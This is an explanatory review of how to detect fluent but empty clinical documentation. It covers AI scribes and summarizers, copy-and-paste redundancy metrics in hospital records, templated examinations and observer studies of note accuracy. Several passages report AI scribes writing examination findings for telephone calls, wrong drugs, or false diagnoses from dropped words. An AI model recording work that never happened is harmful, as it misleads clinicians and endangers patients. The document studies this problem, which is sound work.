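# Detecting fluent but empty outputs from AI summarization and documentation systems

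## How a fluent document can be empty

AI documentation systems write records that people would otherwise write themselves. Most now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two kinds are widely used in medicine. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A record summarizer condenses a patient's existing file, often years of letters and test results, for a clinician who has no time to read it all. Both produce clear, orderly prose, but whether it tells the reader anything about the patient is harder to check. *Empty text* has the structure and tone of a good document but tells its reader little or nothing needed about the case. Anyone who evaluates these systems needs a way to recognise it. Most of the evidence on how to do so comes from medicine, where researchers have studied document quality longest.

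### What the systems do and who uses them

*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes how a scribe records the conversation with the patient's consent and a language model converts the recording into a formatted draft for the clinician to review, edit and sign. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) explains that speech recognition turns sound into words, a second component identifies who said them, and the language model writes the summary. The draft is therefore several steps removed from the encounter, as Kuhn (2026) stresses to clinicians in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. If the second component attributes a sentence to the wrong speaker, the language model may write it up as fluently as the rest of the draft. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*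 notes that the scribes now entering English hospitals and surgeries also produce patient letters, referrals and discharge letters.

Estimates of how many doctors use AI scribes differ by a factor of two. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 British general practitioners (GPs) and found that 40% currently used one, on average in 60% of their consultations. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, surveyed 1,004 GPs in January 2026 and found that 212 (about 21%) used AI for notes in real time. The respondents in the first survey were younger and more often male than English GPs as a whole, but its weighted figure is 43%, so that does not obviously explain the gap. The difference may come from the wording. Blease and colleagues listed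 note-taking as one of several uses, and showed the list only to GPs who had already said they used generative AI, so they would have missed GPs who use a scribe but don't think of it as generative AI. Estimates also differ in Australia, which The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* attributes to a poll that asked about use "in your general practice". A doctor could truthfully answer yes because a colleague used one. The article puts routine personal use closer to 20% than 40%.

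American figures fall in between. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of physicians said they used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category wider than scribes. Doximity, an online network for doctors, found 29% using ambient listening or scribes around the turn of the year, up from 20% in spring 2025. Record summarizers have spread faster in the United States than in Britain. Use of AI chart summaries rose from 12% in 2024 to 28% in 2026 in the American Medical Association's surveys, while only 65 of Blease and colleagues' 1,004 GPs used AI to summarize earlier records. Probably between a fifth and two fifths of British GPs, and perhaps a little over a quarter of American physicians, have AI draft at least some of their notes.

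Evidence on what AI scribes' notes contain has not kept up with the tools' adoption. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a study by England's patient watchdog, reports that health service organisations have been told to set up scribes "at pace", though it remains unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Ekstrom looked at six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in real use. Most measured time saved and clinicians' satisfaction, and none reported a structured comparison of how much of the patient's story AI-written and human-written notes preserved. A single reviewer picked the six as illustrations, so better evaluations may exist, but the pattern fits how health systems have promoted scribes, mostly as a way to save time.

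### Why good form used to be good evidence

Readers have long taken good form as a sign of good content, and they had reason to. A doctor who wrote three specific, well-ordered sentences about a patient's chest pain had almost certainly listened to the patient and thought about the pain, because there was almost no other way to produce them. Writing the note also helped the doctor think. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, which reports a review of 27 articles, describes manual note-taking as an aid to clinical reasoning. It adds that some clinicians who use scribes do not recognise their own notes later. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*, an essay critical of the English rollout, argue that a GP who rereads a self-written note can resume an earlier train of thought.

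Even before language models, fluent prose was weak evidence that a document contained the facts. Templates and copy-and-paste already let clinicians fill a page with little effort, and Habboush, Hoyt and Beidas (2018), in *Electronic Health Records as an Educational Tool*, blamed both for "note bloat". Language models make fluency much weaker evidence, because they easily produce prose that is equally smooth whether or not the facts are there. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, gives this as the reason busy clinicians miss mistakes when they glance over a note before signing it.

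It is less certain how often such errors survive the clinician's review. Ekstrom notes that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, is well documented for tools that recommend a decision, but treats its strength for drafted narratives as an open question. The clinician who signs the note was at the consultation and can check the draft against memory, while a colleague who reads the record later has only the note. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of British GPs, 55% of the 141 scribe users rated the output better than standard notes, and 32% met errors often or always. Both can be true of the same notes. But users can report only the errors they notice, and a missing fact is probably easier to overlook than a wrong one.

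### One consultation and four notes

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A patient telephones a GP, and the call establishes ten facts:

1. The patient gets chest tightness on climbing stairs.
2. This has gone on for two weeks.
3. Rest eases it.
4. The patient takes ramipril, a blood pressure drug.
5. The patient takes ibuprofen, a painkiller, every day.
6. The patient is allergic to penicillin.
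7. The patient's father had a heart attack at 52.
8. The GP suspects angina, which is chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart.
9. The plan is an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and an urgent clinic referral.
10. The patient should call an ambulance if the pain comes on at rest.

Here are four notes that a scribe might draft from that call.

> Note A: Chest tightness on climbing stairs for two weeks, eased by rest. Takes ramipril. Takes ibuprofen daily. Allergic to penicillin. Father had a heart attack at 52. Suspected angina. Plan: ECG and urgent clinic referral. Patient to call an ambulance if pain occurs at rest.

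> Note B: Reviewed by telephone. History taken. Medication and allergies discussed. Diagnosis considered. Investigations arranged. Safety advice given.

> Note C: Reviewed by telephone. History taken. Medication and allergies discussed. Heart sounds normal. Chest clear. Diagnosis considered. Investigations arranged. Safety advice given.

> Note D: Chest tightness on climbing stairs for two weeks, eased by rest. Takes ramipril and daily ibuprofen. No known allergies. Father had a heart attack at 52. Suspected angina. Plan: ECG and urgent clinic referral. Patient to call an ambulance for pain at rest.

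Note A states all ten facts. Note B makes six claims, all true. Note C repeats those six and adds two normal examination findings. Note D gets nine of the ten facts right and the allergy wrong.

### Five kinds of emptiness, and plain error

The most obvious problem with note B is *omission*, which means that the document leaves out something the source establishes and the reader needs. The source is whatever the document should report, in this case the telephone call. Leaving out small talk doesn't count, because the reader doesn't need it. A hospital doctor who sees this patient next would not learn from note B that the problem is in the chest. Real omissions tend to be smaller and surrounded by good material. In one of the English cases that Stanciuc describes, a summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

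Note B is also *generic text*, meaning that it would fit almost any patient. A GP could file the same note after a call about a sprained ankle. Generic text and omission often occur together, but they are different faults. Adding the generic phrase "Safety advice given" to note A would waste only a second or two of the reader's time. If the penicillin line were cut from note A, the note would have a serious omission but still contain no generic text.

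*Redundant text* repeats what is already in the record. None of the four notes contains any, because a single call has no earlier record to repeat. Suppose the patient rings again a week later and the GP pastes in note A as the account of the second call. Every sentence is specific, but nobody can tell from it whether the pain has got worse. Anyone who searches the record afterwards also has more to read. Hassey and Gooch cite American audit data from some 100 million consultations, in which doctors spent a third of their time in the record reviewing the chart, more than they spent writing notes. They argue that scribes make the problem worse by writing longer notes than a person would.

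Note C contains *a record of work that was not done*. It lists heart and lung findings from a telephone call, but a doctor cannot listen to a patient's heart over an ordinary telephone line. Commercial scribes have also put examination findings into notes of telephone calls. The findings in note C may be correct, since many patients with angina have normal heart sounds and clear lungs, but they are empty because they are not based on any observation. They are worse for the patient than a gap, because the next doctor may skip an examination that seems to have been done already.

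The last kind, *missing synthesis*, is the hardest to define. Synthesis is the part of a document that interprets the facts, such as a diagnosis with its reasons and a plan that follows from it. Habboush and colleagues describe a trainee's note that has every section properly filled in but doesn't show the reasoning behind its assessment and plan. They also describe a patient who comes in with a headache and, when questioned, reports losing weight without trying. The note can include both facts without showing that the trainee connected them.

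Even note A is open to this criticism. It lists daily ibuprofen near suspected angina but does not mention that regular ibuprofen can raise the risk of a heart attack. The GP never said so on the call, so the note omitted nothing that was said. A scribe works from what people say aloud, and clinicians leave much of their reasoning unspoken. Hassey and Gooch suspect that clinicians will start voicing impressions they once kept to themselves, making part of the consultation a performance for the machine.

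A document with an error, such as a wrong dose, may still be full of content. Note D is informative and useful, but dangerous to a patient who might be given penicillin because of it. A statement that is false or unsupported by the source is usually called a *commission error*. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* likewise lists both omission and commission as risks of AI notes. Stanciuc reports a clear example, a note saying that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac when the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug.

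The line between the two categories is not always clear. One English patient read in an AI-written document that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", and the scribe had dropped the first word. That deletion produced a false statement, so it belongs with the commission errors. The examination in note C fits both categories, since the call does not support it and it tells the reader nothing that anyone observed. The distinction is still useful in practice because a search for false statements could catch the problem in note D but not the one in note B.

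### Terms for measuring the difference

*Faithfulness* is the share of a document's claims that the source supports. *Coverage* is the share of the source's important facts that the document contains. Someone has to decide which facts are important and what to treat as the source. A transcript leaves out anything that made no sound. The University of Edinburgh's review found that scribes can miss facial expressions, gestures and emotional state, and a coverage score based only on the transcript would not reflect those omissions. The telephone example mostly avoids this problem because the GP also had only sound to go on.

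In other methods, people score documents, often on a fixed questionnaire such as the PDQI-9, which has nine items for rating clinical notes. *Inter-rater reliability* is how consistently different raters' scores distinguish between the same documents, beyond what chance would produce. It is a stricter requirement than agreement, because two raters who give every note four out of five always agree, but their scores don't show which notes are better.

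An evaluator may also just flag the documents it considers flawed. The evaluator can be a person or an *AI judge*, which is a language model prompted to evaluate another system's output. The evaluator's *detection rate* is the share of flawed documents it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound documents it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since an evaluator that flags every document has a perfect detection rate.

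## Copied text in hospital records

Redundant text was a familiar problem in hospital records well before language models began to write notes. Electronic records let doctors paste yesterday's note into today's and then edit it, and many edited very little. Hirschtick (2006), in the satirical essay *Copy-and-Paste*, described the results a year after one teaching hospital went electronic. Diagnoses that doctors had already rejected reappeared every day, and notes listed complicated patients as "post-op day 2" for weeks. A cardiologist pasted an intern's note into the cardiology consultation, including the advice to consult cardiology. The essay imitates the practice by printing one paragraph about copying three times. Its serious point is that the length of these notes implied diligence, although doctors could produce them with hardly any thought.

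### How much of the record is copied

*Quantifying clinical narrative redundancy in an electronic health record* (Wrenn et al., 2010) compared each note from 100 hospital stays with the same patient's earlier notes. On average, 54% of a progress note, which doctors write daily, repeated earlier text, as did 78% of a sign-out note, which they write for the colleague taking over. *Evaluating Measures of Redundancy in Clinical Texts* (Zhang, Pakhomov et al., 2011) reports that the repeated share in Wrenn's study grew the longer a patient stayed.

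Wang and colleagues (2017) measured how much of the text in progress notes was typed, copied or imported. The record system at their San Francisco hospital logged how each character had entered a note, so they could sort the text of 23,630 notes from 2016. Copied text came from an earlier note or another document, such as an imaging report. The system inserted imported text automatically, from a template or from current data such as vital signs. The American Medical Association's *Copy, paste, repeat* reports that clinicians typed 18% of the average note and copied 46%, and that the system imported 36%. *How Original*, a conference abstract on the same notes, gives 18%, 50% and 33%, so the typed share is more certain than the copied and imported shares. The typed share is a better measure of a clinician's effort than of new information, because an imported blood result may be the newest thing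 in the note and a typed sentence can repeat what the same doctor typed the day before.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) provides the largest count of duplicated text. It covers all the notes on adult patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system from 2015 to 2020, about 104 million notes on nearly two million people. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Of the duplicated text, 54.1% came from the same author and the rest from someone else. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but part of that rise is probably an artefact, because the collection starts in January 2015 and anything a doctor copied that year from a 2014 note would have counted as new.

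*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing each note only with the same author's previous note on the patient and leaving out notes without one. At an academic medical center in Oregon, the median outpatient note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and the median share of text identical to the previous note rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. Yet copying supplied only 14.7% of the text in 2018, while templates supplied 55.9%. Most of the repetition in those clinics was therefore probably template text that came out the same at every visit, which a ban on copying would not have removed.

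### How programs detect repetition

These percentages depend on what counts as a repeat. Zhang and colleagues define the redundancy of one note against another as the information the two share divided by all the information in the first, so the result depends on which note is being measured. Suppose today's ten-page note contains yesterday's single page in full. Today's note is then 10% redundant against yesterday's, while yesterday's is 100% redundant against today's.

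Wrenn and colleagues used *alignment*, a technique biologists use to compare genetic sequences. A program pairs up the words of a new note and an old one, in order, so that as few words as possible need adding, deleting or changing. The words that match count as repeated. The result therefore depends on word order. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) gives an example of two sentences about a patient with abdominal pain that differ only in the position of "acute". They are 100% identical by shared words but only 73% identical by alignment. The effect can be much larger in a whole note. If a doctor moves the medication list from the end to the beginning, alignment may treat a long stretch of old text as new.

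Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing short pieces of text. Their program takes each run of five consecutive words in the new text, slides it along the old text one word at a time, and keeps the best match. A run's score is the number of words that match, less a penalty for words added or dropped, and the scores are averaged over all runs to give a result between 0 and 1. To test the method, they had two physicians rate 250 pairs of sentences by how much of the first sentence's information appeared in the second. The two physicians' ratings correlated at 0.87 with each other, which is a realistic ceiling for any program. Scores from aligning the full texts correlated at 0.76 with the physicians' average rating, and scores from the five-word method correlated at 0.78. The five-word method's correlation rose to 0.82 when the program ignored common words such as "the" and treated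 different forms of a word as the same.

Steinkamp and colleagues used a blunter rule that allows no partial matches. If ten consecutive words have already appeared in the patient's record, all ten count as duplicates. The program then moves forward one word and checks again. Ten words seldom recur in the same order by chance, so nearly everything the program marks is a true repeat, whether someone pasted it or a template produced it.

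A program can also look for new information in a note. *Navigating Longitudinal Clinical Notes with an Automated Method for Detecting New Information* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple statistical model of which words follow which in a patient's previous notes. A sentence counts as new if its word pairs are unlikely given those notes, and as redundant otherwise. The *new information proportion* is the share of a note's sentences that contain new information. The model found 71% of the sentences that physicians had marked as new, and 72% of the sentences it flagged were ones physicians had marked.

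In 2,918 notes on 100 patients with several conditions each, about 55% of a note was redundant with the one before it. Comparing it with the previous ten notes raised that figure by 11 percentage points, and comparing it with the previous twenty raised it by another 4. Clinicians evidently reused the latest note far more than they searched the record for older material.

### A stale sentence in a daily note

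Two invented notes on a patient with pneumonia show what these scores can detect. On Tuesday morning, a nurse stopped the patient's oxygen because he or she no longer needed it, before the doctor wrote the second note.

> Monday: Admitted with pneumonia in the right lung. Needs two litres of oxygen through a nasal tube. Started amoxicillin. Repeat chest X-ray on Thursday.

> Tuesday: Admitted with pneumonia in the right lung. Needs two litres of oxygen through a nasal tube. New rash on chest. Repeat chest X-ray on Thursday.

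Tuesday's note has 25 words. The ten-word rule marks the first 16, which form an unbroken run, as duplicate, or 64% of the note. It misses the X-ray sentence, which is only five words long and follows different text. A five-word window counts that sentence too, raising the duplicate share to 84%. One of the note's four sentences is new, so the new information proportion is 25%.

All three numbers reasonably describe how little text is new. They also help the reader find the four-word mention of a rash, which could be a reaction to the amoxicillin. But none of them identifies the sentence about oxygen, which is now false. A duplication check treats it the same as the sentence about pneumonia, which is equally old but still true. Somebody has to check the patient or Tuesday's oxygen chart to catch the false sentence.

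### What copying does to patients

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) reports that kind of check in an American intensive care unit, where the copied share of trainee doctors' notes had risen from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 of these notes with drug charts, test results, orders and specialists' recommendations, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Only 58 of the errors (11%) were statements that had gone out of date, like the oxygen sentence. These were more common in notes with more copied text, though the correlation was weak (0.22).

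Omissions made up 61% of the errors and were no more common in heavily copied notes. Some may not have been real omissions, because the reviewer masked the typed and templated text, and an antibiotic missing from the copied part could have been in the typed part. The reviewer also did not check typed text for errors, so the study cannot show that copying is less accurate than typing.

There is little evidence on whether such errors harm patients. In *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (2017), Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 51 publications and found only two studies that related copying to clinical outcomes. One of them is Singh, Giardina and colleagues' *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (2013), which examined 190 missed or delayed diagnoses at two American health systems. The clinician had pasted earlier notes into the visit note in 7.4% of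 these cases (about 14), and copying mistakes contributed to the error in 35.7% of those (about 5). Singh and colleagues give no figure for pasting at visits where the diagnosis was right, so we can't tell from their data whether copying makes a missed diagnosis more likely.

In the second study, Turchin and colleagues examined lifestyle advice for people with diabetes. According to Tsou and colleagues' summary, patients whose notes contained newly written records of one more counselling episode a month reached their blood sugar target at about four times the rate (a hazard ratio of 4.35). Copied statements of the same advice had no effect, perhaps because nobody had given the advice. Doctors who write new notes may also be more attentive in other ways, but either way the copied sentences were much less informative than the new ones.

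Individual cases show how copying can do harm. The admission note for a patient with a history of blood clots in the lung said that the patient should receive heparin to prevent another. Nobody ordered it, but doctors copied the statement for five days, presumably believing that the patient was getting the drug. The patient returned soon after discharge with a new clot. In another case, a note recorded that an infant had not been exposed to tuberculosis, despite recent travel to a country where it is common. Clinicians copied that statement for two weeks, until an emergency department diagnosed tuberculous meningitis. In a case resembling Hirschtick's joke about "post-op day 2," a physician told the family of a comatose patient that the patient had just had surgery, because the notes had said so every day for five and a half weeks.

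Grattan and colleagues cite further studies in which heavily duplicated notes were associated with more readmissions and more hospital infections. Much of that association could arise because very sick patients stay longer and accumulate more copied text. They also cite a finding that readmissions fell where hospitals banned copying, which is harder to explain away, although the bans did not last. It seems clear that copying spreads statements that are no longer true, and likely that this sometimes injures patients, though nobody has a good estimate of how often.

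### Why clinicians copy anyway

For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one academic health center, and all of them said that copying can put errors into notes. They also valued copying because it saved time, helped teams follow a patient from day to day, and reproduced a radiologist's report exactly, where retyping might garble it. In a survey that Tsou and colleagues cite, 82% of physicians wanted copying to continue.

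Steinkamp and colleagues make a stronger argument, that repetition keeps important facts in view. A doctor with ten patients to see will not read hundreds of old notes, so a penicillin allergy recorded once, three years ago, is likely to be missed. They call this problem *scatter* and measure it by how many notes a reader must open to find 500 words of new text. Telephone call notes contain little duplicate text but average only 42 new words each, so a reader must open about twelve. Hospital admission notes average 798 new words, so one is enough. Most types of note had either a lot of duplication or a lot of scatter, so the researchers warn hospitals against simply banning copying.

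The argument holds for facts that stay true and matter every time, like the allergy, but it is weaker for facts that change. If the doctor had checked the oxygen on Tuesday and found that the patient still needed it, writing the same sentence again would have told the night staff that nothing had changed. But a pasted sentence looks the same, so once readers know that colleagues paste, they can no longer take a repeated finding as a sign that someone checked again. This is probably the best reason for Tsou and colleagues' first recommendation, that record systems should make copied text easy to identify.

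A duplication score measures novelty, which is only loosely related to value. A repeated allergy counts against a note each time it appears, even if it is still important. New text can also be worthless. Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with a physician's reading of two patients' records. One note scored high for novelty mainly because the clinic had introduced a new template with a line about glucose monitoring. Another scored fairly low although it recorded a new symptom, eye twitching, that the physician considered significant.

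People also find value harder to judge than novelty. The two physicians who marked new information for that study agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues' *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (2017), four medical students marked only new information that was clinically relevant, and their kappa was 0.53. The raters and notes differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with people agreeing more easily on what is new than on what matters.

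### Longer notes and reworded text from AI scribes

AI scribes seem to lengthen notes, as Hassey and Gooch complained. Wong's *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (2026) reports a quality improvement study in which clinicians with scribes spent modestly less time on documentation and produced longer notes. A larger study followed scribe use at five American hospitals for more than two years. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a saving of 16 minutes, or 10% of documentation time. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) adds that the saving was per eight-hour session and that the study did not assess note quality.

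Extra length is weak evidence that a note is empty, because the added words might be small talk or symptoms that a hurried doctor would have left out. Outpatient notes in Oregon had also grown by 60% in the decade before 2018, so a fair comparison needs notes that clinicians wrote without a scribe in the same period. Someone would then have to check what the additional sentences contain.

It is less clear whether AI notes also resemble one another more. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles Between Physicians and Large Language Models* (2026) measures redundancy in notes that physicians and language models wrote on the same psychiatric cases. Its measures include the share of distinct words in a note, the similarity between the note's sentences, and how far a compression program can shrink it. Because these measures apply to one note at a time, they can be used to detect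 repetition within a note, but not similarity between a model's notes on fifty different patients. Detecting that similarity would require comparing notes across patients. The hospital studies of copying did not do this either, since they compared each note with the same patient's record.

Those older methods also have a blind spot that matters much more now. Steinkamp and colleagues point out that their program finds only exact duplicates and misses paraphrases. For human notes this was a minor weakness, because a busy doctor who wants to reuse a paragraph has no reason to reword it. A language model rewords as a matter of course. Suppose that one drafts Tuesday's note from Monday's and a remark about the rash:

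> The patient came into hospital with right-sided pneumonia and is on two litres of oxygen a minute by nasal cannula. A rash has appeared on the chest. Another chest X-ray is due on Thursday.

This note shares no run of five words with Monday's, so its measured duplication is zero with either the five-word or the ten-word window. It contains the same information as the pasted version, including the false statement about oxygen. Logs of where the text came from, like those Wang and colleagues used, would probably not help, because nobody pasted anything.

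Early attempts to solve this by matching meaning gained little. When Zhang and colleagues' 2017 program treated closely related medical terms as equivalent, it found 87% of the relevant new sentences instead of 85%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 64% to 62%. Replacing terms one at a time also could not have matched a rewritten sentence to its original. Current language models are much better at recognising that two passages mean the same thing, so an AI judge could probably identify the reworded note as a repeat, but it would still need Tuesday's oxygen chart to identify which part was no longer true.

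When software rewords every sentence, human readers also lose a clue. In Turchin and colleagues' study, newly written advice was associated with better blood sugar control and pasted advice was not, so a reader could learn something from the wording alone.

Record summarizers have a related problem, because the copied notes are their source. If six doctors pasted the line about oxygen, the record contains it six times and the nurse's correction perhaps once. Grattan and colleagues mention a growing concern that copied errors will contaminate language model output. Checking the summary against the record might not catch the mistake, since six notes repeat it.

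## Templated examinations checked against what happened

A program can find pasted text because the original is still in the record. Template text is harder to catch, especially at a first visit, when there are no earlier notes to compare. In Medical Economics' *If it wasn't done, don't chart it* (2026), the retired family physician William Sheahan describes seeing a doctor about an ulcer on one toe. Sheahan wore long jeans and took off one shoe and one sock. The note described the ulcer correctly, then reported normal lymph nodes, skin, pulses, reflexes and sensation from an examination of both legs that had not taken place. Sheahan wore jeans again at a visit a month later, and the note from that visit listed the same findings.

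A duplication check could have flagged the second note. The first contained nothing that would have looked wrong to a stranger.

### How a note fills itself

Two parts of a note are especially easy to fill automatically. The *review of systems* records the patient's answers to questions about symptoms, organ by organ. The *physical examination* records what the clinician found by looking, touching and listening. Healthcare Dive reports that some record software can fill the required fields in both. Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, describe the templates used in US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. A clinician picks a template, which inserts generic text, such as stock wording for the examination, or lists of the patient's own medications, allergies and test results. The same note can therefore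 contain both stock sentences and real data. Other systems use drop-down lists, checkboxes or short codes that expand into whole paragraphs.

The trouble with templated examinations comes mainly from default findings. If a doctor doesn't examine the abdomen and types the note on a blank page, the note contains no abdominal findings. But if the template already contains "abdomen soft, not tender", the note records a normal result unless the doctor remembers to delete it.

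One hospital's switch from paper to electronic notes in July 2012 fits this account. Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes*, reviewed 500 notes from before and after the change. They chose patients with any of five conditions whose physical signs do not come and go, so they knew what a proper examination should have found. The conditions, as listed by Fierce Healthcare, include an amputated leg and a permanently irregular heartbeat. Expected findings were omitted more often in the paper notes (41.2%) than in the electronic notes (17.6%), but the electronic notes were inaccurate far more often (24.4%, compared with 4.4% on paper). The comparison cannot isolate the effect of templates, because the new system changed much else and clinicians were still learning to use it.

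Payment rules encouraged doctors to fill every section. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began tying payment to documentation, and its rules listed the body systems a note could cover. A doctor who documented more systems could justify a higher charge. Lawyers also encouraged fuller notes with the maxim that if something wasn't recorded, it wasn't done. Sheahan argues in response that it is fraud to record something the doctor didn't do.

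Medicare relaxed its rules for office visits in 2021, and Sheahan notes that the charge now depends mainly on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the time spent. The templates are still in use even though the incentive for them is gone. Frayha (2025), in *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes*, complains that bulky templates make it hard to find what matters in a colleague's note.

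### What an auditor can see on the page

Professional auditors are not much better able than other readers to spot false entries. ICD10monitor's *False and Nonsensical Medical Records Reportedly Not Unusual* acknowledges that they may have no way to identify one without a visible error or other warning sign. Sheahan suggests that one such sign is the same unedited template in note after note, whatever the patient's complaint. That could expose a careless doctor, but it would not show which examinations had taken place.

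False physical examination entries can be hard to spot even for readers who know the facts of the case. In *Patterns of Misrepresentation of Clinical Findings on Patient Notes*, Sandella describes a licensing examination for American osteopathic physicians in which candidates see twelve actors playing patients and write a note on each. The physicians who rate the notes know the facts of every case, so they can spot a false allergy history. False physical examination entries are harder for them to spot because the findings vary less from one actor to the next.

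The examiners therefore also use a program to pick out candidates who scored below average on questioning and examining the actors but above average on their notes. Physicians then compare those notes with video of the encounters. The program can flag a good note as suspicious only because someone has scored the encounter separately.

Between 2007 and 2010, 24 of 12,510 candidates failed for repeated false entries. Their notes contained 662 false entries, including 284 examination findings. The failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because these candidates knew that false entries could fail them and the examiners counted only persistent offenders. The kinds of error are more informative. Neurological findings made up 117 of the 284, and Sandella suspects that candidates performed part of a grouped test, such as the reflexes, and recorded the whole group. Some may have believed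 they had tested the whole group.

### Observers in two emergency departments

The most direct test comes from Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*. Observers followed nine emergency medicine residents, licensed doctors still in specialist training, through 180 encounters at two American teaching hospitals. Audio recorders captured the questions the doctors asked. The observers, mostly trained undergraduates, ticked off each examination manoeuvre on a checklist as it happened. To keep the doctors from writing more careful notes than usual, the researchers told them the study was about how they spent their time.

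The researchers then compared the notes with these records, one body system at a time. For the examination, they counted only entries that implied an action an observer could see. "Lungs clear to auscultation" qualified, because it means the doctor used a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not. Observers confirmed 760 (53.2%) of the 1,429 body systems with such an entry and did not see the other 669 examined. Another 272 systems contained only text that no observer could have checked.

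The recordings confirmed a smaller share of the review of systems, 755 of 1,961 systems (38.5%). Much of the shortfall comes from one stock phrase. In more than half of the notes, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that phrase, the confirmed share rises to 54.2%. Doctors claimed to have covered a median of 14 systems per note, while the median conversation covered five.

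The unconfirmed examinations were concentrated in parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. The table gives the number of examinations recorded and the number that observers did not confirm.

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
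| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Only 7 of the 101 examination entries related to the patient's complaint lacked confirmation, compared with 75 of the 155 other entries. The doctors had nearly always examined the part of the body the patient complained about, and much of the remaining documentation was probably template text. The false entries are therefore less dangerous than they appear from the headline figure, because few of them concern the problem being treated. They could still mislead a doctor who later sees the same patient about a different problem, such as an earache.

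UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds* overstates the evidence. The study covered two sections of the note, and an unconfirmed entry was not necessarily invented. A commentary, *Electronic Health Records* (2019), points out that the undergraduate observers may not have recognised a variant of a test, such as a different way of checking the Babinski sign, a foot reflex. When two observers were present, they agreed closely, but both could have missed the same manoeuvre. The supervising physician also signed each note and may have examined the patient when no observer was there.

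Other features of the study favoured the doctors. A single manoeuvre confirmed a whole body system, so a doctor who listened to the heart once could have recorded several other heart findings without any of them counting as unconfirmed. Pressing on the neck counted as examining both the neck and the musculoskeletal system. Poor observation is also unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the table shows that observers confirmed all eight ear, nose and throat examinations in patients who had come about those parts. But observers could more easily have missed a quick look down the throat of someone with stomach pain, so some of the 49 unconfirmed examinations in that column may have taken place.

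Human scribes helped write about half of the notes. With a scribe, 53.6% of examinations were confirmed, compared with 52.8% without one, so scribes seem to have made little difference, although the study was too small to rule out a difference.

### Actors with hidden recorders

In *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues replaced the visible observer with eight actors, who visited 36 physicians unannounced and secretly recorded the visits. Each actor was trained to play one of four cases. In 105 notes, the researchers counted 181 findings that had not occurred, about 1.7 per note, and 455 that had occurred but were missing. Nine in ten notes contained at least one error.

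Because of the false entries, 21 notes supported a higher charge than the recording did, and four supported a lower one. Forty visits qualified for the second-highest of five payment levels based on the notes, compared with 23 based on the recordings. This imbalance does not show that the doctors padded their notes for money.

These are counts of errors, so they do not give a confirmed share to compare with Berdahl and colleagues' 53%. The four scripted cases are also simpler than real clinic patients, many of whom have several illnesses and a long history with the same doctor. The hidden recorders could not pick up a silent examination.

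Some older research appears to contradict the finding that observers could confirm the examination section only half the time. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, covers studies that compared medical records with observed or recorded visits. When clinicians had not done something, the record correctly left it out in a median of 90% of cases in one study and 97% in another.

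Both percentages can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose a doctor performs 10 of 100 possible checks, and the note lists those 10 and 9 others. The note correctly leaves out 81 of the 90 checks the doctor skipped, or 90%. But only 10 of the 19 checks in the note happened, or 53%. A reader sees only those 19, so the second figure is the one that matters for judging a note.

### Good ratings and unverifiable content

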